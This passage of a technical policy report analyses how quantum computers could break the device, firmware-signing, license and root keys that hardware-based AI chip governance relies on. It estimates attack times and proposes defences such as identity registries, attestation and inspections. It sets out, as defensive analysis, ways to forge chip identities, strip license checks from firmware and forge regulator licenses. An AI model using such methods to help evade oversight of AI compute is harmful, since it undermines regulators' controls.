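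A machine that recovered 80 keys a day would take 125 days to recover 10,000. At one key a day it would take 27 years, by which time the chips would be long obsolete. To finish within 3.9 years, it would have to average about seven a day, which is also the rate extrapolated for P-384 on the smaller cat-qubit design. The type of key matters even more for 10,000 keys than for the whole fleet. If the chips used RSA-3072 device keys, a surface-code machine taking two weeks per key would need about 380 years.

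Larger clusters are better protected because forging their chips' identities requires recovering more keys. Epoch AI says that frontier AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At 80 keys a day, recovering 100,000 keys would take 3.4 years, which leaves little time to use the chips afterwards. But the project could start using chips before then, since each recovered key covers one more chip.

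Recovering a device key for every chip already smuggled into China would take a quantum computer decades. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. At 80 keys a day, recovering 660,000 keys would take about 23 years. This assumes that each H100-equivalent is one chip, but the unit measures computing power, so the number of chips could be higher or lower.

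Someone who physically possesses a chip may also be able to extract its key without a quantum computer. The defences against copied identities are the same in either case.

### Several machines and cheaper attacks

All the figures so far are for one machine breaking one key at a time. Device keys are independent, so ten machines would need a tenth of the time. Recovering 10 million keys within 3.9 years would take about 90 machines if each recovered 80 keys a day, or about 300 if each recovered 23. Ninety machines with up to half a million physical qubits each would have up to 45 million in total.

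State reuse, which carries the first half of one attack over to the next key, could raise a machine's output to at most 144 keys a day on a 256-bit curve. At that rate, 10,000 keys would take about 70 days and 10 million would take 190 years. The method suits device keys well if a manufacturer uses the same curve for every chip of a generation, which seems likely.

Batching nine attacks on one machine takes 27,000 logical qubits. A machine that size could instead run 18 copies of Google's larger circuit in parallel and recover about 1,400 keys a day. At that rate, recovering the keys of the 10,000-chip cluster would take a week, and those of 10 million chips about 19 years.

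These improvements put the identities of one cluster's chips at risk long before those of the whole fleet, and governance hardware bought now may still be in use when larger quantum computers arrive.

### How one recovered key could stand for many chips

All these times also depend on the verifier noticing when two chips use the same identity. A device key can sign any number of reports, so if nobody compares them, an evader can recover one key and load it into thousands of devices, all of which will pass the signature check.

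A customer who rents a GPU checks a report from one machine and cannot tell whether the same identity has appeared elsewhere. A dishonest provider could recover the key of one genuine H100, then show that chip's identity to a thousand customers whose work actually runs on cheaper or modified hardware. A service that receives reports from many operators, as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does, could compare them to look for duplicates.

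The relevant number in the division is the number of distinct identities the verifier requires, however many chips the attacker has. If the verifier doesn't check for duplicates, that number is one, and even a very slow machine is fast enough. Babbush and colleagues expect that if the first CRQC is a slow-clock machine, it will be limited to "at-rest" attacks, which target keys that have been public for a long time. A device key is such a target because it stays the same for the life of the chip. A neutral-atom machine that took a month to recover one P-384 key would still let an attacker produce unlimited false reports.

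### Checks that force an attacker to break one key per chip

By keeping track of chip identities, a verifier can again force an attacker to break a separate key for each chip it forges. The manufacturer would keep a registry of the public key of every chip it sells, along with the buyer and the chip's expected location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes something similar for confidential virtual machines, which are rented computing environments whose contents the cloud provider cannot read. Verifiers would look up each attestation key in a shared list to see whether another machine was already using it. The list could be a public log, like those that record website certificates, or be stored on a blockchain.

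According to the same paper, several virtual machines on one computer may share a certificate chain, so the same identity can legitimately appear more than once. The rule is simplest when each computer runs one virtual machine, because the registry should then show exactly one attestation key per computer.

A registry alone doesn't stop copying, because the copied identity belongs to a registered chip. The verifier also has to limit each identity to one live session. It could send every registered chip a fresh random number at short intervals, require a signed reply, and raise an alarm if a second session used the same identity. An evader trying to get 10,000 chips accepted at the same time would then need 10,000 different identities.

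Security keys, the small devices that people use to log in to websites, already have a simple form of this protection. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) describes how it works under FIDO2, the standard for these devices. The device and the website each keep a counter. At each login, the device adds one to its counter and sends the new number, which the website accepts only if it is higher than the last one. If a thief logs in with a copied key, the website's counter moves ahead of the one on the owner's device. The owner's next login then sends a number that is too low, which reveals that a copy exists.

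AI chips could include a similar counter in their reports, but a counter works only if the original chip keeps reporting. An evader who owns both the chip and the copy can stop the chip from reporting. Someone copying the identity of another owner's chip would look for one that has already stopped reporting because it is broken, in storage or scrapped. The registry therefore has to record when chips leave service, which shipment figures such as Epoch AI's do not show. Verifiers also have to investigate when a chip stops reporting without explanation.

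When a duplicate appears, the manufacturer can revoke the identity, as NVIDIA already can for the H100. But revocation also hurts the honest owner, because the key is burned into the chip and cannot be replaced. The chip would permanently lose its ability to attest unless the manufacturer provided another way to identify it.

### Inspections and checks without keys

Digital checks cannot catch an evader who recovers 10,000 device keys and uses them to answer from ordinary computers in an approved country, because every identity is on the list and every session is unique. An inspector who visited the site would find no chips.

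Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose an operator reports 100,000 chips at approved sites, but 10,000 of them are somewhere else. An inspector who picks 29 at random has a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If the 10,000 were scattered among 10 million chips belonging to many operators, the inspector would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a much more demanding inspection, in which a verifier takes a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and scans them for hidden circuits. Counting chips and comparing their serial numbers with a registry doesn't require a laboratory, but it does require access to the buildings.

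It may also be possible to recognise a chip without a key. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each processing unit in a GPU takes to reach different parts of the memory. The pattern of delays works as a fingerprint. On one GPU it barely changed during six hours at full load, and a classifier told two GPUs apart every time.

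The test used only five GPUs, and the two that the classifier told apart were different products. The evidence that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model comes from earlier research by others.

Alpay and Alpay combined the fingerprint with network timing. Using probes around the world, they located a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. They say the fingerprint also defeats relays, because a stand-in would answer with its own pattern of delays. A quantum computer would not help an evader pass this check. However, Alpay and Alpay describe the method as suited to cooperative hosts, and an evader who owned the original chip might record its pattern in advance and have the stand-in replay it.

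### Identities that no chip ever had

An attacker who recovers a root key can invent device keys and issue valid certificates for them, without breaking the device key of any real chip.

A registry of sold chips helps expose invented identities because they would not be on it. But if the manufacturer signs the registry with an RSA or elliptic-curve key, an attacker who recovers that key can add all the invented identities. Verifiers could guard against this by keeping their own copies of the registry and questioning any sudden increase in the number of chips.

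### When the claim of infeasibility holds

A single early CRQC could not forge the identities of millions of chips by breaking one device key at a time. Even at 80 keys a day, it would need more than three centuries to break the keys of 10 million chips. Forgery at that scale becomes feasible with dozens of fast machines, or with fewer if each can attack many keys at once.

The claim also assumes that verifiers pool their reports, accept each identity only once at a time and reject any that the manufacturer never issued. Without a shared check for duplicates, an attacker could use one device key to support any number of false reports. If verifiers accept any identity with a valid certificate, an attacker could use one root key to forge as many identities as needed.

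Whether an attacker could forge the identities of all the chips in a single cluster depends mostly on the speed of the quantum computer. Breaking the keys of 10,000 chips would take about 27 years at one key a day, longer than the chips are useful, but only about four months at 80 a day. It also depends on the attacker's resources. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that designers should state which adversaries a mechanism can resist instead of calling it tamper-proof, and it distinguishes companies avoiding costs from well-resourced groups in permissive countries. A company trying to avoid license fees is unlikely to get months of time on one of the first CRQCs. A government that owned one might, but it would have to decide whether one cluster was worth 125 days of the machine's time when breaking a single shared key could affect far more chips.

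## Firmware-signing keys

The firmware-signing key gives more direct control over a chip than any other shared key, because the chip runs only software signed with that key. An attacker who recovered the key could remove the governance rules from the firmware and sign the modified version, and every chip that trusts the key would run it.

### How a Hopper GPU checks its firmware

The small security processor that starts first on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, written for developers of an open-source driver called Nova, describes the steps:

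1. The FSP's fixed code, in read-only memory, checks and starts the FSP's own firmware. The driver on the host computer waits until a register on the GPU shows that the FSP is ready.
2. The driver puts the next piece of firmware, called the FMC, in the computer's memory. It then sends the FSP a message with the firmware's address, its SHA-384 hash (a longer relative of SHA-256), a public key and a signature.
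3. The FSP checks the signature against the hash and the public key. If they match, it starts the FMC.
4. The FMC loads the GPU's main control firmware, GSP-RM, checks it and starts it.

On Hopper, the public key and the signature are each 384 bytes, the size used in RSA-3072. To check an RSA signature, the FSP raises it to a publicly known power, divides by the number N in the public key, and tests whether the remainder matches the hash, encoded in an agreed format. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes.

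The driver supplies the hash and the public key along with the firmware, so neither protects the firmware on its own. The FSP must therefore hold some permanent record of which keys to accept, or anyone could sign firmware with a new key pair. The Linux documentation doesn't describe this record. Other published designs store a hash of the accepted keys in fuses, tiny links on the chip that the manufacturer can permanently burn.

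### Newer chips seem to use elliptic-curve keys

The same documentation gives RSA-3072 for both generations, but the firmware files for data-centre Blackwell chips don't match this. Tabi (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, listed the lengths for five chips in a June reply on the Linux kernel mailing list about extracting FMC signatures.

| Chip | Public key | Signature | Key type that fits these lengths |
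|---|---|---|---|
| GH100 (Hopper) | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | RSA-3072 |
| GB100 (data-centre Blackwell) | 97 bytes | 96 bytes | P-384 |
| GB202 (consumer Blackwell) | 97 bytes | 96 bytes | P-384 |
| GB10B (another Blackwell chip) | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | RSA-3072 |
| GR100 (apparently Rubin, Blackwell's successor) | 97 bytes | 96 bytes | P-384 |

A P-384 public key is 97 bytes long, consisting of two 48-byte coordinates and a one-byte marker, and a P-384 signature is 96 bytes, consisting of two 48-byte numbers. These lengths closely match the ones Tabi listed, but the use of P-384 remains an inference, because Tabi doesn't name the algorithm and put a row of question marks after the 97. An earlier message in the discussion had described the keys as RSA-3072, which would make them all 384 bytes long. The day before Tabi's list, Hubbard (2026), another participant, had replied that he recalled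 repeatedly seeing shorter lengths on one GPU architecture, though he wanted to check. The driver code that NVIDIA (2026) has since published accepts keys and signatures of up to 384 bytes and fills unused space with zeros.

If the inference is right, a quantum computer could break the newer chips' key sooner than the older chips'. A surface-code machine would take about an hour to break a P-384 key and about two weeks to break an RSA-3072 key.

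### Why governance depends on this key

In Petrie's proposed offline-licensing design, the license check, the usage meter and the regulator's public key are all part of the firmware. Someone who can sign firmware could remove the license check, stop the meter from counting down, or replace the regulator's public key with their own and issue themselves licenses. None of this requires the regulator's private key, so guarding that key well would not prevent it. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, to sign each license. That would help against the theft of one regulator's key, but the rule that counts the signatures would also be in the firmware, and altered firmware could omit it.

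Each startup stage has to trust the stage before it. The FMC checks GSP-RM, so an altered FMC could start any version of GSP-RM, whoever signed it. Separate keys for these two stages would not make an attack harder, since breaking either key would be enough to get past a license check in GSP-RM.

A chip owner evading governance already controls the machine on which a forged update would be installed, whereas most attackers would have to find a way into someone else's. Gu and colleagues found that the FMC and GSP-RM come bundled with the driver, which loads them into ordinary, unprotected memory on the host computer. NVIDIA's security design for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from the company running the machine, assumes that the operator may be hostile and may try to install altered firmware. Such attempts fail because the altered firmware lacks a valid signature.

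A forged signature also works at any scale, because one forged firmware file would run unchanged on every chip that trusts the key. Petrie argues that designers should worry most about attacks that someone can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. He considers physical tampering a smaller threat because it may need expensive equipment and may not work reliably on every chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to resist, but includes cryptographic attacks.

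All this applies to licensing in firmware, which Petrie presents as the quick version. He expects a hardware version could follow in new chips within two to four years. If circuits on the chip enforced the license and held the regulator's public key, altered firmware could not simply skip the check.

### What would still stand in the way

Rollback protection would not stop a forger, who can write any version number into the file before signing it. The chip's version counter would still keep out old firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, for example, rules out going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier on Hopper systems that run its confidential-computing features with version 1.8.0 or later. Petrie warns that if a manufacturer signs one release with a security hole, owners who never raised the counter past it can exploit the hole indefinitely. The manufacturer can normally close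 the hole by fixing the firmware and having owners raise the counter. Once an attacker has the signing key, raising the counter does not help, because the attacker can give the next forged version a higher number.

An early quantum computer might not break the firmware's encryption. According to the guide to its DGX H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA encrypts their firmware with AES, a symmetric cipher, using keys of at least 128 bits and a different key for each class of firmware. Shor's algorithm doesn't apply to AES, and Grover's would need about 2<sup>64</sup> sequential steps to find a 128-bit key, which would take more than half a million years at a million steps a second. An attacker who could sign firmware but not encrypt it would produce a file that decrypts to nonsense.

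This protection has several gaps. If each class of firmware has a single key, every server of that type must hold the same secret, so extracting it from one machine would expose them all. Encryption also doesn't reliably prevent changes. In CBC, the mode NVIDIA uses, someone who knows part of the original file can alter that part predictably, though the change scrambles the preceding 16 bytes. Under the secure-boot requirements of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, encrypted firmware still needs a signature. The startup steps in the Linux documentation include no decryption of the FMC, so the protection may not cover the firmware where a license check would probably sit.

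Some boards carry a second root of trust, a separate chip made by Microchip that checks the FSP's firmware before the GPU starts. This check does not block the attack, because the FMC and GSP-RM arrive from the host computer after the check is done, and an attacker can replace them without altering the FSP's firmware. If the chip used its own signing key, an attacker would have to break two keys to alter the FSP's firmware itself.

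During a supply shortage, NVIDIA offered six Ampere cards (the generation before Hopper), including the A100 80GB, in versions without the external chip. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products without CEC*, these versions keep secure boot and rollback protection but cannot attest their firmware or revoke a signing key.

Manufacturers built key revocation to deal with leaked keys. Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside a chip, is one example. Its specification comes from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), an industry group for open chip designs, with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's contribution is not evidence that its GPUs use the design. In Caliptra, the fuses hold one hash covering a set of the manufacturer's keys, plus revocation bits for each type of key, including four for elliptic-curve keys. Burning a bit permanently retires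 the matching key, and the manufacturer signs later firmware with another key from the set.

Burning a fuse to revoke a stolen key works for chips still in the factory and for owners who want to stay protected, but an evader would not install the update that burns it. The manufacturer also has to know that someone has recovered the key, but a quantum attack on a public key leaves no trace. Spare keys of the same type also help little, since an attacker who took an hour to break one P-384 key could break four in an afternoon. A manufacturer can slow this down by publishing only a hash of each spare key. The attacker then couldn't start on a spare key until the first firmware signed with it came out.

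Remote attestation has the best chance of catching altered firmware. If fixed code on the chip measures the firmware before running it, altered firmware produces measurements that don't match NVIDIA's reference values, and the verifier rejects the report. To pass this check, the attacker would also have to forge the reference files, which have their own root certificate.

The protection depends on which parts of the chip the attacker can take over. Gu and colleagues conclude that a processor called SEC2 probably writes the attestation report, and that only SEC2 can read the device key. SEC2 also runs firmware, and if the recovered key signed that firmware too, an altered version might use the chip's genuine device key to sign a false report. An evader with 10,000 chips could then fake every chip's report by breaking one key instead of 10,000. Nobody outside NVIDIA can say whether this is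 possible. Gu and colleagues could not determine how the GPU starts SEC2, because the handover happens inside the hardware.

Attestation also works only if someone asks for a report and acts on it. Offline licensing exists partly to govern chips that have no network connection, and a chip that never reports cannot fail the check. Petrie would have the regulator ask for a report before issuing new licenses, but an owner whose firmware ignores licenses has no reason to request new ones. Even where reports are compulsory, an owner could restart a chip with genuine firmware to answer an occasional request, then switch back. Requests at short, unpredictable intervals would make that impractical.

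### Why the key is hard to replace

When a website's key leaks, its owner can get a new certificate the same day, and browser makers can change which roots they trust through an ordinary update. The first stage of a chip's startup has no equivalent fix. The Open Compute Project requires this stage to be unchangeable, for example code in read-only memory, because an owner who could rewrite it could bypass the signature check. It also calls for a design that lets the manufacturer revoke or rotate the verification key.

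In practice, the manufacturer has to prepare any key rotation before the chip leaves the factory. On NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and other devices, the fixed startup code checks the next stage with keys held in write-once fuses, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. In an earlier version of Caliptra, described by the CHIPS Alliance, one hash in the fuses covers four elliptic-curve keys and thirty-two keys for LMS, a type of signature with no known efficient quantum attack. The manufacturer can switch between those keys, but a key outside the set would not match the hash.

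NVIDIA could still repair the upper part of the chain with an update. The FMC is ordinary firmware, so a new version could check GSP-RM against a new key, even one of a different type. That wouldn't stop someone who held the old FMC key, because they could sign an FMC without the new check. A lasting repair requires changing the FSP's fixed code, which means new chips. The FSP's message format is another obstacle, because it only has room for a 384-byte signature and the main post-quantum signatures are all longer.

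### What NVIDIA does not disclose

Public sources give the order of the startup stages, the contents of the message to the FSP, and the key lengths. They don't show how many signing keys NVIDIA has for each product line, or whether one key signs the FSP firmware, the FMC, GSP-RM and the SEC2 firmware. They also don't show whether the external chip on some boards trusts a different key, or how many spare keys, if any, a Hopper GPU would accept.

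Anyone with the firmware files can work out some of this. Each FMC file contains the public key for its signature, so they can count the keys in current use at that stage. The lengths in Tabi's list already show that GH100 and GB100 have different keys, and that the Blackwell family has at least two. They don't show whether GB100, GB202 and GR100 share one. Spare keys would appear in the files only if NVIDIA had signed something with them.

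On Ampere chips, a firmware image called FWSEC, which handles part of the startup, carries several RSA-3072 signatures and a field for signature versions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. This may be because the same image has to work on chips whose fuses are in different states, for example after NVIDIA has retired a key. But the documentation doesn't explain the field, and the signatures could also come from one key applied in different ways.

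### Reach and lifetime

A key's reach is the number of chips whose governance fails if an attacker recovers the key. The most reasonable guess is that a firmware-signing key covers one product generation, because chips of the same design run the same firmware. Epoch AI's count implies that NVIDIA had shipped about 10 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Spread over two or three generations, that is roughly 3 to 5 million chips per key. The number for Blackwell will be higher if sales continue through 2026 and 2027, and higher again if GB100 and GR100 share a key. If NVIDIA used a separate key for each board model, the reach might fall to hundreds of thousands of chips. The total is a published estimate, but the per-key figures are arithmetic based on assumptions about how NVIDIA divides its keys.

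The key stays valuable for as long as chips that accept firmware signed with it do useful work. Epoch AI's median time from a chip's release to the last leading model trained on it is 3.9 years. That is a low estimate of the chip's useful life, since older chips can still run models or train smaller ones. Developers of the Nova driver were still documenting the startup of Ampere GPUs in 2026, six years after NVIDIA released them. If the company sells a generation for two or three years and each chip lasts four to six, the key remains worth attacking for six to nine years after the first sale.

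A generation of chips that goes on sale in 2027 will be in service until sometime between 2033 and 2036. Gershteyn and Alber put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer by 2035 at about one in six, so most chips sold today will probably be out of service before anyone can forge their firmware. The risk is higher for each later generation that ships with the same kinds of key.

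Speed would matter little to an attacker, because the public key becomes available with the first firmware release and a two-week attack would take up less than 1% of even a six-year lifetime. Even a neutral-atom machine that took about nine months to break an RSA-3072 key could leave its operator several years to use the result. If the chips' owner refused updates, a forged firmware file would keep working until the chips wore out.

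## Regulators' license keys

Under offline licensing, an attacker could also forge the license that a chip's firmware checks, without changing the firmware itself. Anyone who recovered the regulator's license key could sign licenses that every chip under that regulator would accept. So far the threat is hypothetical, because there is no public evidence that any regulator holds such a key.

### No license key in use yet

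The licenses in this section are small digital files that a chip reads. They are unrelated to export licenses, which are government permissions to ship chips abroad.

Congress has not required license keys. The Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but not switch them off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that prohibited any feature able to disable a chip without due process and postponed performance throttling until after a feasibility study. NVIDIA's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, also appears not to include licenses, based on the description in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

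Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who used to design chips, plans a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to have an operating license and verify it, according to Infobae. He earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls.

The closest product on the market to a regulator's license key is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip, with no regulator involved. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a precedent but call research on licensing AI hardware "nascent". Petrie roughly estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

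### How a license works

A regulator can switch off a chip more reliably by withholding its license than by sending a stop command. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

A license in Petrie's design grants one chip a set number of clock cycles and carries a serial number, the license ID. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been used. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, such as energy or the volume of data moved to memory, and suggest that tracking several would make tampering harder.

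If the allowance runs out and the chip has no other license stored, it sends an error message and stops computing until it receives another license. Switching the chip off also erases any remaining allowance.

The devices don't need a network connection to be licensed. The owner can read the device IDs, send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal, and carry the licenses back on a physical drive. Petrie suggests that manufacturers distribute the licenses from their existing servers, while the regulator alone decides who gets them.

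The chip needs to record used license IDs in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie prefers spare fuses, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If it has none, the chip could instead create a request containing random data at every startup and wait for the regulator to sign it.

### What a recovered key allows

The time needed to recover a license key would depend on the regulator's signature scheme, which Petrie doesn't specify. A surface-code machine would take about an hour if the key used P-384 and about two weeks if it used RSA-3072. The attacker would find the public key in the firmware file. Encrypting the file might not hide it, because with ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve scheme, anyone can calculate the public key from one or two signed licenses.

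A forged license has to pass the same checks as a genuine one, but the forger decides what it contains.

| Check | What it prevents | How a forged license passes |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID matches the chip | One license unlocking many chips | The forger writes in the ID, which the owner can read |
| License ID is higher than any already used | Using a license twice | The forger chooses a higher number |
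| Cycle allowance is reasonable | Negative or absurd allowances | The forger stays within whatever the firmware accepts |
| Signature matches the regulator's key | Counterfeits | The forger signs with the recovered key |
| Expiry date, in some other designs | Use after that date | The forger writes a later date |
| Random data from the chip, in Petrie's alternative | Replaying an old authorisation | The forger signs the new data, as the regulator would |

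The device ID still limits each license to one chip, and the license ID still prevents reuse. A forger would therefore have to make more licenses, but each takes an ordinary computer only a fraction of a second. If each license lasted just under eight days, as in Petrie's example, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 1,300 a day. The quantum computer would need to recover only one key to make all of these forgeries possible, whereas faking the identities of the same 10,000 chips would require recovering 10,000 device keys.

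A forger can forge licenses without physically tampering with the chips or owning them. A government that had recovered the key could send licenses to anyone who supplied a list of device IDs, and could do so for years without sharing the key.

Forgery could also disable chips. A forged license with the highest ID the format allows would make the chip reject every later license, including the regulator's. But an attacker would have to load that license onto somebody else's machine, which is much harder than unlocking their own.

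Some limits would hold even against someone with the key. If each license used up one fuse and the chip had 100 to spare, eight-day licenses would run out after a little over two years of continuous use. This works only if the firmware caps how much use each license allows, because otherwise a forger could cover the chip's whole working life with one license. The cap would also bind honest owners, and Petrie proposes larger allowances to avoid running out of fuses. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes another kind of ceiling. People affected by an AI agent pay to support or oppose its operation, and the outcome determines the computing budget in a signed license. A separate hardware mechanism fixes a maximum that no license can exceed. A forger could issue a license that the participants had rejected, but could not raise the maximum.

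Chandra and colleagues write that whoever holds the license signing key is the governance authority. After a successful attack, the attacker would also hold the key, and the chips could not distinguish the attacker's licenses from the regulator's.

Breaking a regulator's license key could affect more chips than breaking a firmware-signing key, which probably covers one product generation from one manufacturer. Petrie's design isn't tied to any particular chip, and he suggests keeping the same license format when a hardware version replaces the firmware one. If the regulator also kept the same key, it would cover several manufacturers and generations. If the scheme covered the roughly 10 million AI chips outside the United States, one key could unlock all of them.

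### Why the regulator might not notice

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development. It lists forged licenses as a major enforcement risk and calls for secure key management. This would protect the key from theft, but it would not alert regulators if someone calculated the key from public information. The use of forged licenses would not alert them either, because the chip checks licenses offline and sends nothing back.

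Remote attestation can detect altered firmware, but by default it would not detect a forged license, because the chip would still run the genuine firmware and its measurements would be correct.

Genuine firmware does help the regulator by keeping an accurate record. The attestation reports that Petrie wants as a safeguard against hoarded licenses could also expose a forgery. If the regulator had issued 12 licenses to a chip and the chip reported using number 40, something would be wrong. A careful forger would reuse the numbers of genuine licenses and increase only their allowances, so the report would also need to include the total cycle count. That count would have to survive a power-off, which requires rewritable memory that the owner cannot alter.

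An evader would also have to recover the chip's device key to falsify such a report, so mandatory reporting could make forging licenses nearly as slow as forging identities.

Licensing schemes normally make chips report by withholding the next license from those that don't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tying renewal to reports of a chip's activity, location or compliance with other limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a variant in which chips periodically send certificates of the work they have done and lose some functions if they get no confirmation of receipt. Someone with the key that signs licenses could renew them without the reports, and could also forge the confirmations if the same key signed those. The duty to report would then depend on law, contracts or inspections.

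A regulator would still have some indirect evidence. If the owner of 10,000 registered chips stopped applying for licenses, the chips should be idle, and the site's electricity meter might show that they weren't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Here the regulator only needs to know whether the chips are running, which is easier to tell, at least in a building that contains only AI chips, because any sustained load would be suspicious. An evader could avoid suspicion by still applying for a modest allowance and forging the other licenses. Smuggled chips would not be in the regulator's records, though infrared imaging can sometimes reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre.

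### Replacing a recovered key

In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the signed firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update, without new hardware. The regulator would generate a new key pair, the manufacturer would sign firmware containing the new public key, and owners would install it and raise the rollback counter so that the old version could no longer run.

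Owners who depend on genuine licenses would have a strong reason to install the update, because once the regulator signed only with the new key, chips with the old firmware would reject its licenses and soon halt. Petrie suggests further incentives for chips already sold, such as making updates a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

An evader would refuse the update that replaces the key, keep the old firmware and go on using forged licenses. Replacing the key therefore cannot recover chips that have already escaped the regulator's control, but it does stop other owners from turning to forged licenses later. It might also help identify the evaders, because every owner who needed the regulator would have moved to the new key, leaving fewer chips to investigate.

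The regulator would have to suspect a breach before starting any of this. Changing the key on a schedule would remove the need for suspicion, but a quantum computer could break each new elliptic-curve key as easily as the last.

If an attacker has the firmware-signing key, the regulator cannot restore control by replacing its own key, because altered firmware can skip the license check.

### Off-switches built into the chip's circuits

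Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would remove this dependence on firmware. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would perform a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while it had an allowance. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

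Every block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip passes to the regulator through the owner. The regulator signs the number, and the block checks the signature with ECDSA and increases its allowance. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old license.

The large number of blocks defends against physical tampering. An attacker with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing circuits, would have to make thousands of precise changes to each chip without damaging the logic beside them. The blocks contain only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. Altering the firmware would not help either, because the design treats everything outside a block as untrusted.

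The number of blocks on a chip matters much less to a forger than the number of keys those blocks trust. Petrie writes "public key(s)" without saying whether there would be one or several. He recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not expose them all, but he doesn't propose a separate key for each block. If all the blocks on a chip trusted the same key, a forger who recovered it could sign licenses for every block. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second, which one ordinary server could produce.

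Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit how many chips each recovered key could unlock. If each key covered 100,000 chips, unlocking 10 million would require recovering 100 keys, which would take 100 days at one key a day or about 30 hours at 80 a day. An evader whose 10,000 chips all came from one batch would still need only one key.

Replacing a key would be much harder than in the firmware version. The public key would sit in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the circuit pattern. Petrie chose this because it reduces the risk that someone could misconfigure the key after manufacture. But no update could change the key, so chips already sold would accept forged licenses for as long as they lasted.

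Petrie lists quantum computers among the threats to his design. He proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use quantum-resistant signatures and some that use no public-key cryptography. A forger with the elliptic-curve key could then satisfy only some of the blocks. The rest would keep blocking their share of essential operations, so the chip's results would be wrong unless the attacker physically disabled those blocks.

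One alternative block shares a secret 256-bit key with the regulator and uses AES-256, which Shor's algorithm cannot attack. Another uses no cipher. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and the regulator holds a copy. For each license, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the regulator must supply the bits stored there. Petrie assumes about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most half of the bits. An attacker who had recorded every revealed bit would still have to guess about 25 bits for the next license. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying every combination would take about a year for a single block.

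Both alternatives require secrets on the chip, so a physical attacker again has something to extract. Giving each block its own secret limits what one extraction reveals, but the regulator would also have to store a copy of every secret. Anyone who stole those copies could issue licenses for the blocks without a quantum computer.

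## Root certificate authorities and the keys beneath them

An attacker who recovered a firmware-signing key or a license key could change what chips do. A certificate authority vouches for other public keys by signing certificates. An attacker who recovered its key could deceive anyone who checks chips remotely, but could not control the chips. A regulator that attests an NVIDIA GPU relies on NVIDIA's signatures to establish whether the chip is genuine, which firmware NVIDIA has approved, and whether it has withdrawn any of the certificates involved.

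### The five certificates of a GPU

Gu and colleagues found that an H100 GPU supplies the verifier with its attestation and device identity certificates, while the driver on the host computer supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier uses its own copy of the root but can safely take the provisioner and model certificates from the driver, because a false one would lack a valid chain of signatures to the genuine root.

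The chip holds two of the five private keys, its attestation key and device key. NVIDIA holds the provisioner, model and root keys.

NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes where the company keeps comparable keys for its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack. The root key is in a central service and the second-level key is at headquarters. Each manufacturing facility has several third-level authorities, which certify devices directly. NVIDIA lists one second-level certificate and four third-level ones for the switch trays of its VR NVL systems. If GPUs follow the same pattern, their provisioner keys are at the factories, and each chip generation has several.

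A verifier checks the signatures, asks about revocation, and makes sure the report is fresh. In Intel's (2026) sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the report must contain the random number the verifier sent, and a firmware identifier in the certificate chain must match.

The table shows what an attacker could do with each key, including three shared keys outside the five-certificate chain. The holders of the upper GPU keys are inferred from the switch trays.

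| Key | Probable holder | What it signs | What recovery allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA, central service | Model certificates and its own | Any number of false chips of any model |
| Model | NVIDIA, headquarters | Provisioner certificates | Any number of false chips of one model |
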